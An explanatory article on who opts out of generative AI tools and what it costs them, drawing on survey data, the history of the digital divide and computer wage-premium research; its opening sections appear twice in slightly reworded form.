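# Who opts out of AI tools and what opting out costs them

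## What counts as opting out of AI

Opting out of AI means deciding not to use generative AI tools, either at all or for particular tasks. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video or computer code in response to a request in ordinary language. Most people encounter it through a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which answers questions and drafts documents. Programmers use coding assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and edit software. Companies have also added generative AI to existing products, notably search engines and office software.

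In February 2026, 51 percent of American adults never used a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a poll of 5,119 people. Most of them had probably not opted out. Some had never had a reason to try a chatbot, and others did not know how. Any estimate of what opting out costs has to separate these people from those who decided not to use chatbots.

### Why complete abstention is hard

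People can avoid chatbots by not opening them, but AI summaries appear at the top of search results whether or not anyone wants them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same Pew poll that 60 percent of adults read these summaries, another 10 percent were not sure whether they did, and 49 percent used chatbots. So at least 11 percent of adults read the summaries but don't use chatbots.

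Household devices make opting out even harder to define. About a third of adults have a smart speaker, and 18 percent have a doorbell with AI features. Much of this is not generative AI. A doorbell that recognises a parcel doesn't generate text, and a person who objects to chatbots may not mind it. When Pew asked how often people interact with AI of any kind, the lowest answer offered was "less often" than several times a week, so respondents could not choose "never".

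### Kinds of non-user

A non-user is a person who reports no use of generative AI in the period a survey asks about, whatever the reason. A refuser is a non-user who has decided not to use AI, such as a translator who has thought about what chatbots are doing to her trade and will not open one. A passive non-user has made no such decision but lacks occasion, awareness, skill or access. An example is a retired bus driver who has heard of ChatGPT on the radio but never had a reason to try it. If a survey asked only whether they use AI, both would answer no.

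Some people refuse AI only for certain tasks, or only after trying it. A solicitor who lets a chatbot summarise long judgments but writes every client letter herself is a selective user. A teacher who paid for a subscription for one term, got tired of correcting its worksheets and cancelled is a lapsed user. He may have decided against AI as firmly as the translator did, and with more experience of it, or he may just have lost interest.

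Some people don't use AI because their employer blocks it or they have no internet access. A bank clerk who can't open chatbot sites at work may still plan her holidays with one at home, so she is a non-user in a workplace survey and a user in a survey about home life. The ban also hides whether she would have chosen to use one at work. A farmer in rural Zambia with no internet connection has no choice at all. Microsoft's *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 12 percent of Zambia's working-age population used AI in 2025, compared with 34 percent of those with internet access. Worldwide, nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, according to Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025). People without access are passive non-users, whatever they would choose if they had it.

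To separate refusers from passive non-users, a survey has to ask people whether they chose not to use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau did so in its Household Pulse Survey of 16–25 June 2025 (*June 2025 HTOPS Household Pulse*, 2026). Ford and Ford (2026) analysed the answers of 7,209 adults in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, written for the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank. Among non-users who gave a clear yes or no, 32.4 percent had actively opted out.

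Ford and Ford calculated that percentage after dropping everyone who answered "Not sure", which shrank their sample of non-users from 2,645 to 2,062. If the dropped people split the same way as the rest, refusers made up about 14 percent of American adults. If none of the dropped people had opted out, the share was nearer 11 percent. On those assumptions, there were two or three passive non-users for every refuser. The true number of refusers could well be higher, because Ford and Ford looked for them only in households where nobody used AI, so the translator isn't counted if her husband uses ChatGPT.

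Pew instead asked non-users how likely they were to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of non-users answered "not at all likely", or about 20 percent of all adults. I would not call all of these people refusers, since the bus driver can be quite sure he will never need a chatbot and still have nothing against them.

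## What counts as opting out of AI

Opting out of AI means deciding not to use generative AI tools, either at all or for particular tasks. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video or computer code in response to a request in ordinary language. Most people encounter it through chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which answer questions and draft documents. Programmers use coding assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and edit software. Companies have also added it to existing products, notably search engines and office software.

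In February 2026, 51 percent of American adults never used a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a poll of 5,119 people. Many of them had not opted out, because some had never had a reason to try a chatbot and others did not know how. Any estimate of what opting out costs has to separate these people from those who chose not to use chatbots.

### Why complete abstention is hard

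Chatbots are easy to avoid because a person has to open one to use it, but AI summaries appear at the top of search results whether or not anyone wants them. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report from the same Pew poll that 60 percent of adults read these summaries, another 10 percent were not sure whether they did, and 49 percent used chatbots. So even if every chatbot user also reads the summaries, at least 11 percent of adults read them but do not use chatbots.

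Household devices also make it harder to define opting out. About a third of adults have a smart speaker, and 18 percent have a doorbell with AI features. Much of this is not generative AI, and a person who objects to chatbots may not mind a doorbell that recognises parcels. When Pew asked how often people interact with AI of any kind, the lowest answer offered was "less often" than several times a week, with no option for "never".

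### Kinds of non-user

A non-user is a person who reports no use of generative AI in the period a survey asks about, whatever the cause. Some non-users are refusers, who have decided not to use AI, such as a translator who has thought about what chatbots are doing to her trade and will not open one. Others are passive non-users, who have made no such decision but lack occasion, awareness, skill or access, such as a retired bus driver who has heard of ChatGPT on the radio and never had a reason to try it. A survey that asks only whether people use AI cannot distinguish the two groups.

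Refusal can also be partial or come after a period of use. A selective user uses AI for some tasks and deliberately keeps it out of others, like a solicitor who lets a chatbot summarise long judgments but writes every client letter herself. A lapsed user has tried AI and stopped, like a teacher who cancelled his subscription after one term because he was tired of correcting the worksheets it produced. He may have decided against AI as firmly as the translator did, and with more experience of it, or he may just have lost interest.

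Some people do not use AI tools because someone else has made that decision for them. A bank clerk whose employer blocks chatbot sites cannot use one at work, but she may use one at home to plan her holidays. She would then be a non-user in a workplace survey and a user in a survey about home life. Her non-use at work also does not show whether she would use a chatbot there if the bank allowed it.

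A farmer in rural Zambia with no internet connection can't choose whether to use AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, estimates that 12 percent of Zambia's working-age population uses AI, compared with 34 percent of the people there who have internet access. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) reports that nearly four billion people worldwide lack the basics needed to use AI. They are passive non-users, however strongly they might feel about AI if they had it.

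To separate people who refuse AI from those who simply don't use it, a survey has to ask whether they chose not to. The U.S. Census Bureau did so in its Household Pulse Survey of 16–25 June 2025 (U.S. Census Bureau, *June 2025 HTOPS Household Pulse*, 2026). In *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, written for the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, Ford and Ford (2026) analysed the answers of 7,209 adults. Among non-users who gave a clear yes or no, 32.4 percent had actively opted out.

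Ford and Ford calculated that percentage after dropping everyone who answered "Not sure", which cut their sample of non-users from 2,645 to 2,062. Refusers made up about 14 percent of American adults if the people dropped split the same way as the rest, and nearer 11 percent if none of them had opted out. On those assumptions there were two or three passive non-users for every refuser. The true number of refusers could well be higher, because Ford and Ford looked for them only in households where nobody used AI, so the translator would not be counted if her husband used ChatGPT.

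Pew asked non-users how likely they were to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of them, or about 20 percent of all adults, answered "not at all likely". Some of these people are surely not refusers. A bus driver, for example, can be certain he will never need a chatbot without having anything against them.

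Selective users are even harder to count. In Pew's poll, 22 percent of working adults used chatbots but not for tasks at work. That group could include someone who keeps AI out of her job on principle, a clerk whose bank blocks it, and a roofer who has no use for it at work.

### How the question changes the count

Whether the translator, the clerk and the others count as opting out depends on who is measuring and how. *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, covers use in the previous three months. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a tracking page from the polling company Gallup, covers any use at work, however rare. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) relies only on data about what people's computers do, not on survey questions.

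| Source | People covered | What counts as use | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | "Ever" using a chatbot | February 2026 | 49% |
| Ford and Ford, from the Household Pulse Survey | US adults, answering for their household | Any of seven uses in the past two months | June 2025 | 57.1% |
| Eurostat | EU residents aged 16–74 | Using a generative AI tool in the past three months | 2025 | 33% |
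| Gallup | US employees | Using AI at work a few times a year or more | August 2026 | 53% |
| Microsoft | US residents aged 15–64 | Estimated use of AI products | January–March 2026 | 31.3% |

The most surprising difference is between the Household Pulse Survey and Pew. Chatbot use was rising, yet the survey from June 2025 gives a higher figure than Pew's from February 2026. Most of the difference is probably because the Household Pulse figure includes use by anyone in the household. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) first gives the result as 57 percent of Americans, then explains that these adults had reported use by someone in their household. If 40 percent of adults in a town of couples used AI, and nobody's use depended on their partner's, at least one person would use it in 64 percent of homes (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). Real couples resemble each other, so the true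 effect is smaller, but it still raises the household figure. The Census Bureau's list of uses also included AI "integrated into another product you use", which 19.5 percent of adults selected. Pew's chatbot question would miss some of them.

The tense of a survey question also affects who counts as a user. In August 2024 Pew asked adults "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and 33 percent said yes. In 2026 it asked "Do you ever use" one, and 49 percent said yes. The teacher who cancelled his subscription would answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Current use must therefore have grown by at least 16 percentage points, and probably by more.

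Eurostat's figure is lower because it dates from 2025, covers a different population, and comes from a narrower question than the headline implies. According to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026), interviewers asked about using tools such as ChatGPT or Midjourney to create content like text, images or code. Someone who had only asked a chatbot for a train time might reasonably have answered no.

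The share of workers who count as AI users depends mostly on the time window. Gallup's 53 percent falls to 32 percent if only employees who use AI at least a few times a week are counted, and to 16 percent if only daily users are. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55 percent of US workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. But 30 percent of those had not used it in the past week, so only about 39 percent of all workers had. Pew found that 38 percent of working adults use chatbots for tasks at work. Its question named only chatbots, whereas the Census Bureau's examples of AI included voice recognition, so a nurse who dictates her notes could have said yes to the Census Bureau's question.

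Who is surveyed can affect the results more than how the questions are worded. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites two company surveys that put AI use at about 9 percent and 72 percent. The low figure came from a representative sample, in which few firms were large, and the high one from a convenience sample that overrepresented large corporations.

Microsoft's estimate starts from diagnostic data that Windows computers send back to the company. Misra and colleagues calculate the share of a country's people who use AI roughly as follows:

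AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (an adjustment for phones)

The phone adjustment assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers in the same proportions as their general web use, which Misra and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check. Where unusually few users agree to send diagnostic data, as in parts of Europe, the researchers blend the country's figure with the world average, weighting the two equally if the agreement rate is half the global norm. People who switch off diagnostic data may also be more likely to avoid chatbots, in which case the sample underrepresents people who opt out of AI.

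Even so, Microsoft's figure for the United States, 31 percent, is far below Pew's 49 percent from the same quarter. The gap would be wider if Microsoft included people over 64, who use chatbots least. One reason for the gap is that Microsoft's measure excludes AI features inside other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). Another is that the data only partly capture use on Apple devices, according to AFP's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Microsoft's U.S. figure has since risen to 33.0 percent for the second quarter of 2026, with 18.8 percent worldwide, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

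Pew's question is probably the best of the five for finding people who stay away from AI, because respondents answer for themselves and about the present. However, their answers don't distinguish the translator from the bus driver.

### Telling a cost from an older difference

Suppose that in 2026 an accounting firm's bookkeepers who use AI earn $1,230 a week and those who don't earn $1,050. The $180 difference need not be the result of abstaining from AI. In 2022, before anyone at the firm had the tools, the people who later adopted them already earned $1,150 and the others $1,000, perhaps because the later adopters had more experience or better clients. This kind of existing difference between users and non-users is called selection. It is a problem in real data too, since AI use in the Household Pulse Survey rises steeply with income and education.

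Difference-in-differences compares how much the two groups changed instead of where they ended up. The users' pay rose by $80 and the non-users' by $50, so the estimated effect of AI is $30, a sixth of the final pay gap. The method assumes that both groups would have had the same raises without AI. If the firm had been promoting the users faster for years, some or all of the $30 comes from those promotions. A researcher can check whether the pay gap was already widening before 2022.

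If the users won clients from their colleagues, the $30 also includes what non-users lost, because their raises were smaller than they would have been if nobody had adopted AI.

A randomised trial deals with selection by giving AI to half the firm's bookkeepers at random and comparing the halves later. With enough people, the halves should be alike in experience, clients and ambition, so a clear difference afterwards comes from the offer of AI. The firm has to compare everyone in the two halves, including those who had the tool and ignored it, because sorting people by actual use would bring selection back. Some refusers will not sign up for the trial, so the result describes only people who were willing to try. A trial that lasts a few weeks can measure output but will seldom show much about pay.

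### What opting out can cost

A bookkeeper at that firm who refuses AI might finish eight sets of accounts a week while a colleague finishes ten. If she is on a salary, her employer bears that loss at first and her pay stays the same.

Lower pay and lost opportunities come less directly. A worker who opts out may get a smaller raise, lose a promotion to someone else, or be unable to apply for a job because the advertisement asks for AI experience. These losses can follow from lower output, but they can also occur when her output is good and a future employer has no way to see it.

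A penalty is something another person imposes on someone for not using AI. Her work need not fall short. A manager who grades staff on their use of the tools can mark down an employee who refuses them, even if her accounts are as numerous and accurate as anyone's. Penalties also depend on somebody noticing the refusal. A refuser who works alone for her own clients may lose output and income without being penalized. An employee under a mandate, a rule that makes AI use compulsory or part of how managers judge staff, may be penalized at her next review.

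## What earlier research found about people who stayed off computers and the internet

Sociologists and economists spent about twenty years studying people who stayed off computers and the internet. They disagreed about whether these people had chosen to stay off and how much it disadvantaged them. The same disagreements have arisen over people who don't use AI.

### Three levels of the digital divide

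In the 1990s "digital divide" meant a gap in access between households that had a computer and an internet connection and households that had neither. In 2002 the sociologist Eszter Hargittai described a second-level divide, in skill. She asked 54 residents of a New Jersey county to look things up online, and some took far longer than others on the same task. Later researchers expanded the second-level divide to include differences in what people use the internet for.

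The Dutch communication scholar Jan van Dijk arranged these gaps in a sequence in *The Deepening Divide* (2005). He argued that people first have to want the technology, then get it, then learn to use it, before they can do much with it. Free laptops therefore help people who want a computer and can't afford one, but do little for anyone else.

In 2015, Alexander van Deursen and Ellen Helsper described a third level of the digital divide, the difference in what people gain from being online. For example, of two people with the same connection and similar skills, one may find a cheaper mortgage while the other watches football highlights.

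In Belgium, Brotcorne, Damhuis and colleagues describe new inequalities in use that appeared as differences in access narrowed (*Diversité et vulnérabilité dans les usages des TIC*). In the UK, Milner (2017) counted people who were offline together with those who used only one site or went online less than once a week (*15.2 million people still aren't benefiting from the internet*).

All three levels apply to AI. A free chatbot on a phone gives a person access, but telling a sound answer from an invented one takes skill. Benefits depend on whether a worker who drafts reports faster earns more or just gets more reports to draft. People who opt out lose the benefit they would have gotten from using AI, which may be much smaller than what the keenest users get.

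### Whether non-users had chosen to stay away

Early researchers mostly treated people without the internet as people who hadn't started using it yet. In a telephone survey of Americans in October 1995, James Katz and Philip Aspden found that about 8 percent of the sample were current users and about 8 percent were former users. By November 1996, current users had grown to 19 percent and former users to 11 percent.

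Sally Wyatt, a sociologist of technology, sorted non-users by whether they had ever used the internet and whether staying away was their own choice (*Non-Users Also Matter*, 2003). She developed this typology with Graham Thomas and Tiziana Terranova.

| | Stayed away by choice | Stayed away because they had to |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it | Resisters | The excluded |
| Used it and stopped | Rejectors | The expelled |

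The translator who refuses to open a chatbot is a resister. The teacher who cancelled his subscription is a rejector, though he would be one of the expelled if his school had paid for the subscription and then stopped. The Zambian farmer is excluded. The retired bus driver doesn't fit anywhere in the table, because nobody is keeping him from using a chatbot and he has never turned one down. A great many people are in the same position with AI.

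Neil Selwyn, a British sociologist of education, argued that researchers should stop treating non-use as a deficit to correct. He drew on the survey of 1,001 adults and 100 follow-up interviews that Selwyn, Gorard and Furlong describe in *Whose internet is it anyway?* Kellner, Massou and Morelli (2010) report in *(Re)Examining the Non-Use of ICT* that only 8 percent of his sample were strict non-users of the technology, and that they mainly lacked need, interest or motivation. Light users often had a spouse, child or colleague do things for them. Selwyn concluded that dividing people into users and non-users was too crude to describe how they lived with technology.

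In *Older adults use of information and communications technology* (2003), Selwyn and his colleagues found that older people did without computers largely because computers had little relevance to their lives. They proposed involving older adults in changing the technology instead of trying to change older adults.

This argument is weakened by the fact that a lack of interest can itself come from a lack of money, schooling or confidence. Someone who is afraid of looking foolish at a keyboard has a good reason to say that computers bore her. For *Living Offline*, Reisdorf, Axelsson and Maurin Söderholm interviewed middle-aged non-users in Britain and Sweden, who felt that other people expected them to be online. That pressure gives people an incentive to say they don't want to use the internet when they can't.

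### Who stayed offline in Britain and Sweden

Helsper and Reisdorf (2016), in *The emergence of a "digital underclass" in Great Britain and Sweden*, tracked internet use through national surveys from 2005 to 2013. The share of Britons who had never used the internet fell from 32 to 18 percent over those years. In 2013, 86 percent of people in Sweden were online, compared with 78 percent in Britain.

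As fewer people stayed offline, those who did increasingly came from disadvantaged groups. Helsper and Reisdorf compared different groups' odds of being offline, holding age, work and living arrangements constant. In Sweden, the odds for people with only basic schooling were 5 times those for people with higher education in 2007 and 10.5 times in 2013. The odds for retired Swedes rose from 2.9 times those for employed Swedes in 2005 to 5.6 times.

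The change in Britain was smaller. The odds of being offline were 16 times as high for Britons without qualifications as for those with higher education in 2005, and 17 times as high in 2013. The effect of age changed more. People aged 25 to 44 had about a quarter of the odds of people over 65 in 2005, and a tenth by 2013.

Helsper also wrote in an LSE blog post that researchers who knew a person's age, education, employment, health and social isolation could predict with almost 90 percent certainty whether that person was online, up from 75 percent in 2003. This is weaker evidence for an underclass than it looks, because prediction gets easier as nearly everybody goes online. In Britain, guessing that everyone was online would have been right about two-thirds of the time in 2005 and about four-fifths of the time in 2013. Helsper and Reisdorf's model was right 77 and 88 percent of the time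 in those years, so the gap in accuracy between the model and that guess shrank. The Swedish odds ratios are better evidence of an underclass.

The reasons people gave changed too. The table shows the main reason given by people who had never used the internet.

| Main reason | Britain 2009 | Britain 2013 | Sweden 2009 | Sweden 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interest | 62% | 71% | 48% | 61% |
| No skills | 11% | 7% | 18% | 15% |
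| No access | 7% | 3% | 15% | 15% |
| High costs | 7% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

Many of the British people who were offline in 2013 had several reasons, although the table alone suggests that most had simply decided against the internet. Interviewers also let people name every reason that applied. That year, 94 percent mentioned a lack of interest, 76 percent a lack of skills and around 70 percent a lack of access, so many people named all three. Helsper and Reisdorf concluded that people who remain offline accumulate obstacles, rather than new obstacles replacing old ones.

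They doubted that embarrassment explained the growth in "no interest" answers, because people kept admitting to a lack of skills at about the same rate. That seems right, but the steady rate can't show how many of the uninterested would have been interested if they had known how to use a computer. When a survey reports that AI non-users are "not interested", it's worth checking whether they could give more than one answer.

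In Britain in 2013, 41 percent of people who had stopped using the internet said their main reason was a lack of interest, 24 percent said cost and 14 percent said access. Living alone and having no qualifications predicted who stopped, but age did not. These figures are rough because they come from only 91 people.

### Computers, pencils and pay

Economists argued about whether people who didn't use computers earned less because of it. *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1991) used US government surveys from October 1984 and October 1989. Between the two surveys, the share of workers who used a computer on the job rose from 24.6 to 37.4 percent.

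In 1989 computer users earned 38 percent more per hour than non-users. Much of this was plainly selection, since users had more education and worked in different jobs, so Krueger estimated an equation of this form:

log of hourly wage = effects of schooling, experience and so on + α × (uses a computer) + everything unmeasured

The estimated pay premium for using a computer falls as researchers control for more characteristics of workers and their jobs. In 1989 it was about 20 percent after controlling for schooling, experience, sex, race, union membership and similar characteristics. Adding eight broad occupations lowered it to 17.6 percent. Using 44 narrower occupations instead lowered it to 13.9 percent, and adding 48 industries to those lowered it to 11.4 percent. In the published article, Krueger (1993) put the premium at 10 to 15 percent.

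Krueger knew that employers might have given computers first to people who would have earned more anyway. He argued that if this were the main explanation, the premium should have fallen as computers spread to more ordinary workers, but it had risen slightly. He also found a much smaller premium among union members (7.8 percent) than among other workers (20.4 percent). Unions tend to narrow differences in pay for skill, so this fitted the idea that employers were paying for a skill.

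Another of Krueger's results points the opposite way. Among the tasks people did on computers, e-mail was associated with the largest pay premium, which he attributed to its use by high-ranking executives. The result doesn't show that sending e-mails would raise a clerk's pay.

John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke published the best-known objection in 1997. They used large German surveys from 1979, 1985–86 and 1991–92, in which interviewers asked employees about all their tools. They found a wage premium for computer use much like the American one. Using the same regressions, they also found that workers who used a pen or pencil earned roughly 12 to 14 percent more than similar workers who did not, with comparable premiums for calculators, telephones and sitting down at work.

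Almost any worker could use a pencil, so employers had no reason to pay extra for the skill. The wage premium for pencil users must have come from something else about people with desk jobs, such as abilities or responsibilities that the survey did not record. If the method produced a false premium for pencils, it could also have produced much of the premium for computers.

Comparing computer users with non-users at one moment can't settle whether computers affected pay, even with a long list of controls. In *Computers and the Wage Structure*, Michael Handel pointed out that the pay premium Krueger found for computer users was as large as the return to two years of schooling, yet few people need two years to learn to use a computer at work.

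A better method is to follow the same workers over time. *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection* (Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz, 1999) did this with French records that linked employees to their firms. Computer users earned 15 to 20 percent more than non-users, but they had already earned more before they got computers. The return to computer use was about 2 percent. An earlier working paper by Entorf and colleagues found that it could not exceed 4 percent, even after allowing for errors in the data. *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited, Again* (Dostie, Jayaraman and Trépanier, 2006) used North American data on workers and their employers and estimated a return of almost 4 percent. That estimate more than doubled when selection among workers was ignored.

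Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, reopened the argument with the next wave of the German survey, which covered more than 30,000 employees in 1998–99. The wage premium for using a pencil had vanished, but the premium for using a computer was still about 15 percent after controlling for all the other tools. She suggested, calling the explanation speculative, that computers took over routine work and their users moved into analysis and dealing with people, which employers pay more for.

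Spitz-Oener's finding answers the objection based on pencils, but it doesn't rule out that computer users would have earned more anyway. By 1998–99, 57 percent of West German employees used a computer, and pencil use may have stopped predicting higher pay only because computer use had become a better marker of office work. The pay premium for computer use also shrank considerably when she compared people in the same occupation.

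She had a fair complaint, though, about studies that follow workers over time. They compare people's pay before and after they start or stop using a computer, and employers seldom cut someone's pay for stopping, so the studies may understate the premium. Computers can also change pay without rewarding the person using them. For instance, a manager's judgement can become more valuable when her staff have better figures. Even so, these studies are the best evidence here, and they put the direct return to using a computer at perhaps 2 to 4 percent, out of a pay gap of 15 percent or more. Economists have since used pay records to follow Danish AI users in much the same way.

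### What it cost to be offline

Staying offline affected job searches as well as pay, though the effect depended heavily on the period. Peter Kuhn and Mikal Skuterud studied unemployed Americans in 1998–2000 and found that those who searched online did not find work any faster than similar people who didn't. Kuhn and Hani Mansour repeated the analysis with data from 2005–2008 and found that online searchers had spells of unemployment about 25 percent shorter. By then employers had moved much of their recruiting online, and a person who ignored the internet could be out of work for weeks longer.

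Entorf and colleagues found that French workers who used computers were less likely to lose their jobs in a downturn, as long as it did not last too long.

Shoppers paid more offline, though the amounts varied. In 2001, Fiona Scott Morton, Florian Zettelmeyer and Jorge Silva-Risso found that Californian car buyers who used an online referral service paid about 2 percent less, or some $450 on an average car. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that offline British households missed savings of £560 a year on shopping and bills. The firm produced this much-quoted figure for a campaign to get people online. Offline households were poorer than average and bought less, so many of them would have saved less than that.

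Public services posed a harder problem, because people can't switch to another provider. When the British government planned to make services "digital by default", Helsper warned in the LSE Media Policy Project's *The Emergence of a Digital Underclass* (2011) that people with little education and no job would be unable to use them, even where an internet connection was available. Universal Credit, the main British welfare payment, later required most claimants to apply online. In a 2018 government survey, just over half of claimants said they had registered online without help. Others relied on relatives, advisers or job centre staff to claim money they were entitled to.

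It is hard to say how much hardship being offline caused, because hardship also pushed people offline. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Understanding low and discontinued internet use amongst young people in Britain* describes interviews with young people who barely used the internet, many of whom were coping with homelessness, unemployment or bullying, which a broadband connection alone would not have fixed.

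### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Selection affects comparisons of AI users and non-users in almost the same way, because AI users also tend to be richer and better educated. The job-search studies also suggest that how much people lose by refusing AI will depend less on the tool than on how far employers and public offices reorganize around it. Wyatt compared people without the internet to people without cars, who still have to reach the supermarket after it moves to the ring road.

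It is more doubtful that AI refusers will resemble the people who were offline in 2013, who were disproportionately old, poorly educated and isolated. In rich countries, access explains less of who abstains from AI, because nearly everyone with a phone and a connection can already open a chatbot. Some abstainers, like the translator, are also highly skilled and have professional reasons to object.

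People who stayed offline also missed anything available only online, such as some job advertisements, however able they were. A chatbot, by contrast, mostly helps people produce things they could produce in other ways, so people who refuse to use one can still write a letter or do their accounts. Refusing AI is therefore less of a disadvantage than staying offline was, at least until a benefits office replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot.

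The comparison between computers and AI is least reliable for pay. If Spitz-Oener is right, computer users earned more because computers did the routine work and left them the analysis. Generative AI can also do some of the analysis. It could raise the pay of people who use it to do more, or make their analytical skills less scarce and leave them no better paid than people who refuse to use it.

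## Surveys of the public: age, education, sex and country

Age separates AI users from non-users more sharply than almost any other factor. In Pew's poll of February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 34 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 never used a chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 58 percent of those aged 50 to 64, and 77 percent of those 65 and over. The share differs little between the two youngest groups and rises sharply from about age 50.

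Differences by race were much smaller in the same poll, except for Asian adults. Half of Hispanic adults, 51 percent of Black adults and 54 percent of White adults never used chatbots, compared with 29 percent of Asian adults. The Asian figure covers only English speakers, so it doesn't show whether Asian Americans who speak little English use chatbots less, or more because chatbots translate well.

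The age gap is wider in Europe. Eurostat found that 64 percent of EU residents aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI in the three months before its 2025 survey, against 7 percent of those aged 65 to 74. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the gap between age groups at 53.6 percentage points in 2025. According to ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, 36.8 percent of people across those countries used generative AI that year, compared with 14 percent of those aged 55 to 75.

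The table compares the size of the gaps in three sets of 2025 data. The American column uses Ford and Ford's figures from the Household Pulse Survey. The age bands and income brackets differ between columns, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Gap in AI use, in percentage points | US (Ford and Ford) | EU (Eurostat) | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest and oldest | 31 | 57 | 53.6 |
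| Most and least educated | 38 | 27 | about 21 |
| Richest and poorest | 37 | – | about 21 |
| Men and women | 8 | 5 | 4.2 |

The American age gap looks small because the survey counts people as AI users if anyone in their household uses AI. This probably also explains why adults in their forties reported more AI use (65.1 percent) than adults in their thirties (60.2 percent), since people in their forties are more likely to have teenagers. Pew asked people about their own use and found a gap of 43 points between the youngest and oldest adults.

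Europe's measured education gap of 27 points, on the other hand, probably understates the gap among adults who have finished their education. Eurostat's sample starts at age 16, so its least educated group includes teenagers who have not finished school, and teenagers are the heaviest users of AI tools.

Having a use for AI seems to matter a good deal. Three-quarters of students in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025, as did 41.1 percent of people in work and 36.7 percent of the unemployed, but only 12.5 percent of retired and other inactive people. The small gap between the employed and the unemployed suggests that jobs aren't the main thing that draws people to AI. Students have essays to write and unemployed people have application letters, but a retired person may go months without a task that a chatbot would obviously help with. Because most retired people are old, these figures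 can't separate the effect of age from the effect of having left work.

### Refusers among the non-users

These gaps do not show who has decided against AI. Ford and Ford ran two regressions on the same characteristics to identify who made up the 32.4 percent of non-users who had actively opted out. One predicted whether a household used AI, and the other predicted whether a non-user had opted out.

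Both are logistic regressions, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The second one estimates each non-user's probability *p* of having opted out:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × (woman) + *b*₂ × (aged 70 or over) + *b*₃ × (teleworker) + …

Each term in brackets equals 1 if the description fits the person and 0 if it doesn't. The equation also has terms for the other age groups, income, education, race and living in a metropolitan area. The *b*'s are hard to interpret directly, so Ford and Ford converted them into percentage points. For sex, they in effect predicted each non-user's chance of having opted out twice, once as a woman and once as a man, with everything else unchanged, and averaged the differences. On average, a woman who doesn't use AI is 7.5 points more likely to have opted out than a man of the same age group, income, schooling, race and work arrangement.

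The next table compares the two regressions. The last column gives the 95 percent interval, calculated from Ford and Ford's test statistics. The numbers here come from their tables, which differ slightly from their text on a few figures.

| Group, and who it is compared with | Difference in using AI | Difference in opting out, among non-users | Range for opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 and over, with ages 18–29 | −32.6 | −22.3 | −37 to −7 |
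| Graduate degree, with no college | +25.8 | +4.3 | −5 to +14 |
| Income of $150,000 or more, with the lowest bracket | +20.9 | +0.2 | about −10 to +10 |
| Women, with men | −5.0 | +7.5 | +1 to +14 |
| Teleworkers, with everyone else | +12.7 | +10.2 | +2 to +18 |
| Asian, with White | +10.1 | −35.0 | −50 to −20 |
| Hispanic, with White | −4.2 | −10.7 | −20 to −1 |
| Black, with White | −2.1 | −10.6 | −23 to +1 |

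Education and income strongly predict whether people use AI, but they barely predict whether a non-user has refused it. Graduates and people with no college differ by 26 points in use, and a gap that large in refusal would have shown up clearly. Neither regression explains much about individuals, though. On a common measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, the one for use scores 0.135 and the one for refusal 0.066.

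Ford and Ford say the same about age for everyone under 70, but their evidence here is weaker. Non-users in their fifties were 7.5 percentage points less likely to have opted out than non-users under 30, with a range from about 24 points less likely to 9 points more likely. The survey had too few young non-users to detect anything but a very large difference. It is quite possible that 25-year-olds who avoid chatbots in 2025 have usually thought about it and 55-year-olds usually haven't, but this survey can't confirm that or rule it out.

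People over 70 are the least likely to use AI, but those who don't use it are much less likely than young non-users to have refused it. Ford and Ford suggest this may be because older people are less aware of AI, since a person has to know about it before she can decide against it. This fits the OECD's figures on retirement, and it means that the 77 percent of older Americans who don't use AI are probably mostly people like the bus driver.

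The results for teleworkers are harder to interpret because they use AI more than other people, yet those who don't use it are more likely than other non-users to have opted out. Ford and Ford suggest that these non-users may be rebelling against a technology they feel their employers are imposing on them. They also found that teleworkers who use AI worry more about their careers than other users do, by 9.9 points.

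A simpler explanation fits equally well. Teleworkers work at computers with chatbots easily available, so few of them can have lacked an occasion to use AI or access to it. The remaining non-users would then be mostly people who chose not to use it. By that reasoning, refusers should make up most of the non-users in any group with very high use.

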